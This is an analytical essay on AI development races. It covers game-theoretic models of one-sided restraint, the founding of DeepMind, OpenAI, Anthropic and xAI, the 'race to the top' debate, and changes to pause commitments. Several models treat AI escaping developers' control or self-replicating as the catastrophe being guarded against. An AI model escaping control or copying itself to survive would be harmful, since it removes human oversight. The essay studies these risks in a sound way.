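Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by Δ = 0.3, and enmity, *e*, is at its maximum of 1. In equilibrium, the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e* = 0.3, the rival takes no precautions and falls just short of overtaking, and the risk of disaster is 70 percent.

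Now let the leader commit itself to complete safety, whatever happens. The rival is only 0.3 behind, so it can win with any safety level below 0.7. Winning that carefully is worth almost 0.7 to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth 1 − *e*, or nothing. For other values, the rival gains by overtaking if

1 − Δ > 1 − *e*, or *e* > Δ.

(If *e* is smaller than Δ, the leader was already completely safe in equilibrium, and its commitment changes nothing.)

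The risk falls to about 30 percent if the rival takes as much care as it can while still winning. If it still takes no precautions, it wins anyway and disaster is certain. A rival with the payoffs in the model would take more care, since it gets nothing if there is a disaster. But a rival that thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to add precautions now that it can, and one that can't tell how many it can add and still win may not risk adding any.

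Smaller steps can do harm even when the rival is as careful as it can afford to be:

| Leader's safety level | Winner | Winner's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (equilibrium) | Leader | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | Rival | just under 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.6 | Rival | just under 0.3 | 70% |
| 1 | Rival | just under 0.7 | 30% |

At 0.5, the leader gives up the race without giving the rival much room to be careful. A long lead also makes restraint less useful, because the leader could have been fairly safe and still won. With a lead of 0.6, the equilibrium risk is 40 percent, and a leader that insists on complete safety raises it to 60 percent.

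The leader may not consider even the best of these results worthwhile. In the 30 percent case the public is much safer, but a leader with an enmity of 1 places no value on its rival succeeding safely. By its own values, it has given up a 30 percent chance of winning safely and gained nothing.

### One company in three slows down

In that model the loser's precautions make no difference. Gan instead treats every company as a separate source of danger, so a company that slows down removes some of the risk even if it loses.

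Each of the three companies in Gan's model divides its computing power between serving customers, research that makes its AI more capable, and safety research. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and each company chooses how much goes to capability research. The chance of catastrophe per month, called the hazard, rises with the capability of the AI in use and the speed of improvement, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. If the monthly hazards add up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), where e is about 2.718.

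A company that finishes early has a better chance of the commercial prize. A head start of one year over two level rivals raises its chance from a third to 55 percent. Before it accepts another month's delay, the company therefore wants a large enough reduction in hazard to make up for the weaker position. With *N* companies, the reduction required is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value. Gan sets these at 0.25 percent, 0.075 and 0.5, which gives about 8.3 percent. Impatience accounts for 0.25 of those points and the contest for 7.5. The other 0.5 arises because a company that delays alone removes only its own third of the danger but bears the whole cost of its delay.

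Under a common rule, all three companies delay together, so none loses ground and the danger falls at each of them. The required reduction is then only 0.25 percent. That is why the common rule cuts capability research from 50 percent of computing power to 0.06 percent and lengthens development from 18 months to 69. Development doesn't take even longer because computing power doubles every six months. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 5.8 percent, and would fall to 4.1 percent only if every company also put a quarter of its computing power into safety.

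Gan then holds one company to a lower research share and lets the other two respond as suits them best:

| Research share of the restrained company | Rivals' research share | Risk if it slows alone | Risk if all three slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

A company that almost stops its capability research thus achieves 27 percent of what a common rule would. Its rivals slow down only a little. If they had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would be 61 percent under Gan's formula for the industry's hazard. So about 14 points of the 18-point reduction in risk come from the restrained company's own work becoming safer, and only 4 from its influence on the others.

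The rivals might even speed up. When one company slows slightly, the others become more likely to win. Whether they respond by slowing down or speeding up depends on the ratio of the prize to what each company would be worth without it. They slow down if this ratio exceeds *N*(*N* − 2), which is 0 for two companies, 3 for three and 8 for four, so with more companies, the prize must be larger for one company's modest restraint to encourage restraint in others. In Gan's three-company example, the ratio is exactly 3, so a very small slowdown has no effect on the rivals.

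### What the numbers rest on

The starting values of 18 months and 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. The rule still removes most of the risk, but the reduction in percentage points is much smaller.

The result depends more on how productive safety research is. In the main example, a year of research at the usual rate reduces the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. If safety research taught nobody anything, slowing down would only prolong a company's exposure to the danger, so a racing company would not slow down and a common rule would not require it to. A common rule that can delay development by at most 12 months leaves the risk at 47 percent, so most of the benefit of the full rule comes from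 delay beyond the first year.

Companies also choose their research shares once and keep them. They cannot see a rival slow down and then match it, so one company's restraint cannot set off a series of responses.

### If every company published its research

Gan finds one other arrangement that slows companies to the pace of a common rule. If every company immediately publishes all its capability findings, they all work from the same knowledge and none can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each company's research also advances the whole industry, so the company has to account for all the danger its research adds. Removing the contest alone would reduce research to 0.33 percent of computing power, while complete publication would reduce it to 0.06 percent.

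This depends on an assumption that real companies do not meet. If they publish after a delay, the discoverer has a head start for that long, and part of the contest returns. If they keep some research private, they can race on that. The danger in the model is also that AI will escape its developers' control, so it leaves out harm by people who put published findings to bad use. (Nor is it a model of releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, since a company can release one while keeping its best research to itself.)

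Published findings also reach foreign rivals, and there the effect may be the reverse.

### A leading country with a racing follower

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considered one country that leads and another that follows six months behind and never slows down. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. When the leader halts, there is less and less left to copy, so the follower takes longer to catch up than the six months suggest. If *u* is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment of the halt, and speeds are otherwise constant, the leader's room is

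(1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*)/*u*

times its original lead. A follower that copies nothing catches up in six months. One that gets about four-fifths of its progress from copying (*u* = 3.9) needs twelve.

In this setting, a pause by the leader alone lowers the probability of catastrophe nearly as much as a pause by both countries. That probability is 80 percent if the countries race, 29 percent if only the leader pauses capability research for 12 months while continuing its safety research, and 27 percent if both pause.

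The difference is small partly because of a generous assumption that the danger from both countries ends when either one finishes. The leader then only has to finish first and know enough by then to do so safely. If the follower's project stayed dangerous until it also finished, much of the benefit could disappear. If both countries pause for 24 months, the risk is 7 percent under the generous assumption and 79 percent under the stricter one.

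The form of the restraint matters as much as the amount. A research share of 0.06 percent, the best common rule when no foreign rival exists, lets the follower overtake after about 13.6 months. Some gentler rules do more harm than no rule. Gan tested a ceiling on monthly risk, which lowers the probability that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent but raises the global probability of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent. A rule that makes researchers work with older models lowers the leader's probability to 68 percent but raises the global probability to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader late in development, when its AI is already powerful, and the follower then catches up with an AI that is less safe.

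A leader that keeps more of its findings to itself can pause for longer without losing its lead. Halving the rate of copying extends the longest such pause from 12 months to 15.2, and reduces the risk after it from 29 percent to 18. Secrecy therefore helps here, whereas the remedy in the three-company model was complete publication, which removes each company's reason to hurry. The foreign follower hurries regardless of its incentives, and anything it learns from the leader makes it faster. Choosing a policy of openness therefore requires some evidence about whether the rival responds to incentives.

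The leader also has less room for restraint if its rival is strong enough to advance without copying it. Such a rival, with as much computing power as the leader, would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months.

### Slowing down so that a rival can catch up

A leader might slow down, hoping that its rival will do the same once it catches up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, shows when that hope is reasonable. In its model, firms can develop at any speed up to 1, and are in danger only when the best AI gets ahead of safety research, which advances at speed *g*. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's.

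If both firms keep pace with safety research instead of racing, each gives up (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) of growth. If only one slows, it gives up (1 − *g*)*α*, because its rival's progress keeps reducing its profits. Restraint can last only if the hazard of racing is at least as large as the first loss. If the hazard exceeds the second, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

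Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range, where either outcome is possible, with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9, which lies between thresholds of 0.5 and 1. The leader is slightly ahead and slows to the speed of safety research until its rival draws level. If the rival then slows too, both are safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing and the leader has to resume, the leader gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, about 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start. For firms that are already level, permanent restraint by both is worth 0.4 under the formulas, 16 percent more than the 0.345 for permanent racing. So a leader would need only a modest chance that its rival will slow too to make the attempt worthwhile, although a firm certain that its rival will race should not try.

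Even in the equilibrium with restraint, the firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up. So an observer who sees the leader slow down while its rival continues at full speed cannot yet tell whether cooperation has failed.

Hidden capabilities do more harm to restraint the longer they stay hidden. If a firm's progress becomes visible only after a delay *L*, racing in secret can gain it a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps if both firms race afterwards. In the middle range, restraint therefore survives only if *L* is short enough, though the limit is longer when the technology is more dangerous. With the constants above and a hazard that stays the same at any distance beyond safety research, the longest delay that restraint can survive is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. A firm that fears the technology more will tolerate more uncertainty about its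 rival, because racing in secret would also endanger the firm that did it.

### Stopping for good

A firm that can resume loses little by trying restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh make stopping irreversible, so the first firm to stop risks that the other will not follow. In their numerical example, a race lasts one unit of time on average before disaster. Racing forever is worth 1.18 times a firm's current profit flow. Stopping while the rival never stops is worth only 0.74 times that flow, because the disaster still happens and the firm earns less before it. If both stop at once, each can expect 10 times the flow.

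If the rival sees the stop immediately, stopping first beats racing forever when the chance *p* that the rival will follow satisfies

10*p* + 0.74(1 − *p*) > 1.18,

which means a chance of about 5 percent. If the news takes two units of time to arrive on average, twice as long as the race is likely to last, the required chance is about 17 percent. These figures are low because the example is extremely dangerous, and because neither firm has much to lose from stopping when the alternative is near-certain disaster. They also measure only what the firm itself gains. If the rival does not follow, the stop prevents nothing, as the danger depends entirely on whoever is furthest ahead.

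### When a state would pause for its own sake

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, often argue that no self-interested state would join one. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reply in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that this depends on how bad a state thinks losing control would be. In their model, two states each choose whether to race or to pause for maximum safety. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. A safe win is worth 1, and losing a winner-take-all race is worth 0. The harm from losing control is *C*, which can be larger than 1.

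Their formulas give the value of *C* above which pausing is the better choice. The table shows this value for a few cases. A capability lead of 0 means the states are level, and *σ* measures how uncertain the outcome is for a given lead.

| Case | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level states, winner takes all, *σ* = 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
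| The same, but *σ* = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The same as the first, but winning brings a 30% smaller advantage | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| State ahead by 0.2, *σ* = 0.1 | any *C* | 1.4 |
| State behind by 0.2, *σ* = 0.1 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When two states are level and *C* is 5, they are in a world that Roussel and colleagues call Trust, where each would pause if it expected the other to pause and race otherwise. When one state is ahead by 0.2 and *C* is 2, they are in the world of Subversion, where the leader pauses in its own interest but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. With the same lead and *C* above 3.6, the laggard pauses too.

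The leader's restraint helps even in Subversion. On these figures, the leader still wins 62 percent of the time, so its restraint cuts the chance of losing control from 15 percent to 5.7 percent. When states are evenly matched, a pause by just one of them lowers that chance only to about 12 percent.

A moratorium therefore requires governments to consider loss of control much worse than defeat, and it is easier to achieve if victory is uncertain or brings only a moderate advantage. Roussel and colleagues cite public statements by researchers, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes as signs that the perceived harm from loss of control is rising. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not what value of *C* any government would act on, and the paper describes the room for a moratorium as limited at present. The 15 percent figure is the paper's own choice, based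 on expert surveys whose answers varied widely. A "pause" is also milder than the word suggests, because the states that pause can still build superintelligence and win, without risk. This makes it more attractive than an open-ended ban would be.

### Why the models disagree

The models give very different answers to the same question:

| Setting | All race | One restrains itself | All restrain themselves |
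|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, lead of 0.3, careful rival | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| The same, careless rival | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| Gan, three companies | 75% | 57% | 6% |
| Gan, leading country pauses for a year | 80% | 29% | 27% |
| Roussel and colleagues, leader ahead by 0.2 | 15% | 6% | 0% |
| Roussel and colleagues, level states | 15% | 12% | 0% |

Much of the variation comes from different assumptions about whose carelessness can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's precautions count, so restraint by a losing team helps only through its effect on the winner. Gan treats each company as a separate danger, so restraint always removes that company's share of the risk, but seldom much more. Fudenberg and Koh assume the danger comes from the most advanced AI, so a pause by the second-place firm does not reduce it. Which assumption fits may depend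 on the harm. A company's AI can help a criminal whether or not the company is ahead, whereas an AI that escapes control may be dangerous mainly if it is among the most advanced.

The models also differ on whether restraint can spread. In Gan's model, companies would not keep a pledge to stay at the common pace, because each could gain by speeding up and the others could not respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond, and the prospect of a renewed race can deter both from speeding up. This more hopeful result therefore requires each firm to see what the other is doing in time to react.

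Finally, Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is worse than a rival's victory by at most what that victory is worth, and that at the highest enmity the two are equally bad. If Roussel and colleagues made the same assumption for a winner-takes-all race, *C* would be 0 and states that are level in the race would always race. Roussel and colleagues' case for a moratorium depends on allowing a government to regard loss of control as worse than defeat, and whether it does depends on its values as well as its beliefs.

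## Why do developers who fear the technology race to build it?

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies were competing to build the technology then and still are. People who start such companies usually argue that somebody will build powerful AI whatever they do, so it had better be somebody careful. Since 2010, one group of founders after another has used this argument against the companies that came before.

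### From DeepMind to xAI

DeepMind began in London in 2010. Shane Legg, one of its three founders, ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century in 2011. Its early investors included Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer with similar fears. Google bought the company in 2014. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepMind's success was probably a major reason OpenAI was founded.

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman proposed a nonprofit that would treat safety as a basic requirement. Another email, which OpenAI later published, shows that by November he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of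 any technology that might endanger humanity.

The founders and Google differed partly over who should hold power. In February 2016 Musk complained that DeepMind had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In another email, which Tech Emails lists among the trial exhibits, the writers told Musk they shared his fear of an AI dictatorship under DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis.

The other difference was over whose interests count. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports Musk's testimony that Google's Larry Page predicted an AI utopia in 2015 and called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital life. Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because of that insult. If his account is accurate, this was a disagreement in attitude, in Stevenson's sense, so better evidence about the danger would not have ended it.

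Musk said this while suing OpenAI for more than $150 billion, and OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk was bitter about losing a power struggle. The emails from 2015 and 2016 are better evidence because they predate the dispute. They confirm the fear of Google, but the reason Musk gave in April 2016 was that no single company or person should control AI.

OpenAI's arrival immediately drove up researchers' pay. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to his whole team. OpenAI had offered its founding staff $175,000 each, and the next day it added $100,000 to each offer. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would look hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. Two months later he asked for "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result within nine months.

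Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Here the two sides had more values in common, since both feared powerful AI and wanted to build it. In her history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao reports that those who left believed Altman had let them think they had a say in decisions he had already made, including how to release the language model GPT-3. She concludes that they also wanted control for themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, their leader, Dario Amodei (2026), attributes Anthropic's founding to the belief that the danger depends on how people build AI, and that a careful company could improve practices across the industry.

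The people who left had already done much to speed up the field. Amodei had helped lead the work on GPT-3 and argued for making it as large as Microsoft's new supercomputer allowed, so that OpenAI would be far enough ahead to take time for safety work before release. At Anthropic they also competed on capability. In October 2024, for instance, the company was the first large developer to offer a model that could operate a computer.

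In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. He announced xAI that July. The finance researcher David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, notes that Musk presented xAI's "maximum truth-seeking" AI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google, whose models he considered misaligned. By September 2024, xAI was running a training centre in Memphis with 100,000 chips. Its safety record has not matched its founding purpose. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the pause letter, gave xAI a failing grade in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) and moved it from fourth place to seventh.

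### Would the race have started anyway?

The founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI looks like path dependence if a quarrel between two rich men led to OpenAI and OpenAI led to the other two, but the link between the quarrel and OpenAI is weak. Altman's email of May 2015 mentions Google but not the quarrel, so he might have started OpenAI even if the quarrel had never happened. It might have been harder without Musk, who gave at least $38 million and promised to cover whatever part of the $1 billion other donors did not.

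Others were certainly trying to build artificial general intelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 such projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind GPT-3.

But few of those projects had much money. Hao found that before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, no other company had spent nearly as much on language models. Google's leaders had turned down an internal proposal to pool their computing power for one giant model, and Chinese investors wanted proof that such a model would make money. Both changed course after ChatGPT. Google already had the method, the money and a proposal, so it would probably have built such a model eventually. OpenAI seems to have made that happen sooner, but any estimate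 of how much sooner is a guess.

The later links fit the narrow definition of path dependence better. Each company trained people who could start another and gave them a rival to distrust, much as each adopter in Arthur's model draws in the next. Rising training costs also discouraged delay. One of those who left with Amodei told Hao that they were "on a clock", because each generation of models would cost more to train than the last, and anyone who waited to see whether OpenAI improved might no longer be able to afford to compete. Leaving the race also achieves less than it once did, because a company that shuts down now loses its customers and researchers to several others. The chain has continued since xAI. Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI, left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence.

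So particular people and quarrels probably had a large influence on the number of companies and the timing of the race, but the race itself had commercial causes that would have existed without them.

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding companies usually increases the danger, but the model leaves out the founders' belief that they were safer than their competitors.

### The saviour premium

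Tan adds this belief to a race between two players. An AI is worth *V* to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other player. Deploying costs *I*. With probability *π* the AI works as intended, and otherwise a catastrophe costs each player *D*, including the one that held back. The payoffs are then

*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* for the first player, and −(1 − *π*)*D* for the other.

The catastrophe appears in both cases, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Each player prefers to be first whenever *V* exceeds *I*/*π*, however large *D* is.

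Now suppose that a player believes its own AI has a better chance of working than its rival's. Going first is then worth more than going second by

*π*self·*V* − *I* + *D*(*π*self − *π*rival).

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It measures the catastrophe that the player thinks it prevents by getting there before a more dangerous rival, and it lowers the value at which the player will deploy to

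[*I* − *D*(*π*self − *π*rival)]/*π*self.

If *I* = 10, *D* = 100, *π*self = 0.8 and *π*rival = 0.75, a player without the premium deploys once the AI is worth 10/0.8 = 12.5. The premium is 100 × 0.05 = 5, which halves the threshold to (10 − 5)/0.8 = 6.25. But the AI must be worth more than (10 + 20)/0.8 = 37.5 to the player to justify the risk of deploying it.

If the AI is worth 20, for example, the player expects to lose 14 by deploying and 25 if its rival deploys. It therefore deploys first, although neither player would lose anything if neither deployed.

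Greater fear makes the player hastier. If *D* is 200, the threshold for deploying falls to zero, so the player would release an AI with no commercial value to keep its rival from deploying first. But the value needed to justify the risk rises to 62.5.

Both rivals can believe they are the safer one, though at most one can be right. Each then has a threshold of 6.25 and knows that the other may deploy at any moment. If they are equally safe, the premium is zero, and whichever deploys first has lost 5 units to prevent a danger that did not exist.

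The result is very different if the players agree about which of them is safer. Tan's formula then gives the less safe player a negative premium, because it would rather see its rival deploy than take the risk itself. Its threshold is (10 + 5)/0.75 = 20, so the safer player can wait until the AI is worth almost 20 without fear of its rival deploying first.

| What the players believe | Value of the AI at deployment |
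|---|---|
| Each thinks itself the safer (0.8 against 0.75) | 6.25 |
| Both think they are equally safe (0.8) | 12.5 |
| Both agree that one is safer (0.8 against 0.75) | just under 20 |
| *Deployment is worth the risk to the player that deploys* | *37.5* |
| *Deployment is worth the risk to both players together* | *62.5* |

A real difference in safety thus delays deployment if both players agree on who is safer, but hastens it if each claims to be the safer one. A trusted outsider who judged whose precautions were better could do some good without restraining anyone.

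Deploying earlier also makes the AI less safe, because Tan assumes that *π* rises with the time spent on safety research. Suppose that the AI's value doubles every year and reaches 12.5 after five years, when each player has a 0.8 chance of success. Players who think they are equally safe deploy at that point, at a risk of 20 percent. If each thinks it is five percentage points safer than the other, then under the formulas they deploy about ten and a half months earlier, at a risk of 26.5 percent. That increase of 6.5 points is larger than the safety advantage each player thought it had.

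The formula compares going first with going second, so it justifies a rush only if the rival is about to deploy. Tan assumes this, since the model starts with the race already under way. Tan contrasts it with work by Lisa Abraham and colleagues at the research institute RAND, in which players first decide whether to race and a large enough danger can make restraint stable. The incentive to hurry also weakens if the winner does not take everything. If the loser could expect a quarter of the AI's value, the threshold without the premium would double to 25.

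### How the unilateralist's curse differs

Tan presents the lower threshold as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, in which a group acts too often because its most optimistic member decides for everyone. The similarity is limited because Bostrom and colleagues assume that an initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it, and that everyone cares only about the common good. In Tan's model, the saviour premium exists only because it matters who acts, and the players want the prize as well as the common good.

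Fear has opposite effects in the two models. Under the unilateralist's curse, a developer that thinks a release is more dangerous is less likely to go ahead, so the harm comes from whoever worries least. In Tan's model, the player that worries most about catastrophe and trusts its rival least goes ahead soonest. A developer that finds itself alone in favour of a release can escape the curse by deferring to the others. This doesn't work for a developer racing to prevent a catastrophe, because it expects the others to go ahead.

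One of Bostrom and colleagues' examples arguably fits Tan's model better than theirs. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he concluded that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project because he decided he had overestimated the German threat. Rotblat still thought the bomb was dangerous when he confided in his colleagues, but he feared that the Germans might build it and was wrong about how close they were.

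The two problems can also combine. Suppose several companies are equally safe, with *π* at 0.8, and each misjudges its rivals' safety by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. As with the curse, the largest error decides the outcome, because the company that underrates its rivals most has the lowest threshold and moves first. With the same costs as before, that threshold averages about 9 with two companies and about 6 with four, compared with 12.5 when companies judge their rivals correctly.

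### The race to the top

Amodei's case for joining the race does not depend on winning it. He writes that the "race to the top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and using something like market forces to spread them, rather than rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom chose it because of a responsible practice. When one accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that rivals can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them.

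The models of one-sided restraint leave out this channel of influence. In Gan's three-company example, rivals hardly slow down when one company does, because they respond only to their chances of winning the prize. They might respond more if they were also losing engineers. This pressure should be strongest for practices that candidates can see and care about, and weak on a company whose staff do not share those concerns.

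Amodei admits that although a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, despite many mistakes. He now wants the industry to slow down, but he considers halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to countries. He wrote that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could use part of it to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that this works only if the leader wants to use its lead that way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. The same condition applies to companies. A lead gives a company time to be careful, but investors and customers may prefer that it use that time to get further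 ahead.

### Have rivals copied anything?

Amodei has a stake in his account of recruitment, and in it he names neither the practices nor the companies that adopted them. Being interested in a practice is also not the same as adopting it.

Published safety frameworks are the clearest case of apparent copying. In September 2023, Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The timing fits Amodei's theory, but the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so the rivals may have been responding to that request as much as to Anthropic.

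A more recent example is embedded evaluators, outsiders who examine a company's work with access like an employee's. Amodei says that Anthropic committed to them unilaterally, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence then advocated similar steps across the industry. If so, the practice spread through a government and did not depend on rivals fearing they would lose recruits.

In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, an outside review of AI companies, OpenAI led the industry in risk assessment because it ran a wider set of tests and worked with external testers in more varied ways. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth overall. A race to the top should produce results like these, in which a rival overtakes the company that set the example. But the index does not show what caused them, and xAI fell over the same period. It received a failing grade, as did China's DeepSeek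 and France's Mistral.

Rivals can also converge on lower standards. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers the institute's index and includes Mistral's objection that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safety controls. The institute is not a neutral judge of Anthropic, since its chair, Max Tegmark, has publicly campaigned against the company.

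Taken together, this is fair evidence that safety practices spread between companies, but weak evidence that competition for staff causes the spread. Amodei's argument also depends on how much Anthropic's entry has sped up the race, which this evidence doesn't measure.

### The case against joining

Some people who have worked at these companies doubt that they put safety first. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, was resigning from Anthropic because he thought both companies were more focused on beating each other and foreign competitors than on safety.

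On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape human control, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the center's more specific charges that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, has dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and has lobbied to weaken safety bills. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatories within a week, but the share sale still raised over $81 billion.

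The signatories include the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up, so they could hardly agree on what Anthropic should do instead. Another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI. The statement's preamble concedes that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but complains that only Anthropic profits from a reputation for safety. That complaint directly threatens the race to the top, because job candidates who stop believing in the reputation will no longer mention it to other employers.

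Amodei had answered many of these charges a month earlier, in a public reply to Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who had published nine criticisms. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply. Amodei wrote that much of what Calvin objected to follows from the strategy itself, which is far more effective for a company at the frontier. He argued that Anthropic's sacrifices for safety outweigh the items on Calvin's list, and cited its strong safeguards against biological weapons and its support for California's AI safety law, SB 53, when regulation was unpopular.

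In response to the specific charges, he called Anthropic's $500 billion in computing deals ordinary business and defended the change to its pause commitments as necessary flexibility. He accepted that the company could have handled some other matters better, including a remark that "you can't do safety from second place".

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, returned to that last point after Amodei's November essay. A footnote in the essay says that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) argues that Anthropic is running two races at once, one to the top and one to superintelligence, and draws its rivals into both. If a company can set an example from second place, it doesn't have to push the frontier forward to do so. Amodei answers that the example is weaker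 from that position, which leaves open how much influence a company would lose by following closely instead of leading.

Mowshowitz likes the recruiting mechanism but sees a flaw in it. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they do not much care about, and other companies may then overestimate its importance. He thinks the effects are usually good.

His deeper disagreement is about how hard it is to make AI safe. If careful engineering and moderate caution are enough, a company that spreads those habits does a lot of good, even if it speeds up AI development somewhat. Mowshowitz believes even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate. If he is right, the industry sooner reaches a danger that no company in it can handle. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. They might agree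 about every practice that rivals have copied and still disagree about whether Anthropic should exist.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and another signatory, allows that the saviour's argument might be sound. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says he is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one could do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that task has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Amodei can point to legislation he proposed the same month, which would limit the speed of AI development for every company. Soares argues that Anthropic's conduct still falls well short of what its leaders say they believe about the danger.

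## What became of promises to pause?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's written promises explain only part of what the companies did. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training new models if its safeguards fell behind what the models could do. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, saying that rivals might not stop too. Nine months later it delayed its next model anyway, and by then OpenAI had paused its own training twice.

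### The pledge of 2023

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to hold back a model or stop training it if the required safety controls were not ready. The policy set out a series of AI Safety Levels, each with its own required controls, and models with more dangerous abilities needed a higher level. The commitment was unilateral, meaning that it bound Anthropic whatever its rivals did.

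Anthropic has revised its policy many times, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a log of the changes. In October 2024 the company extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided as an automatic trigger for stricter controls. In May 2025 it removed theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats that its third safety level had to protect against, eight days before it first applied that level to a model.

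These changes made the promise easier to keep, but competition does not explain every step by which it weakened. The reasons recorded in the log are technical and do not include competition. For instance, Anthropic had found that testing every three months led its staff to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. Some revisions also made the policy stricter, such as one that added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

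More than a year before Anthropic replaced its promise, it added an exception based on rivals' behavior. A footnote in the October 2024 edition let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

### Why Anthropic replaced it

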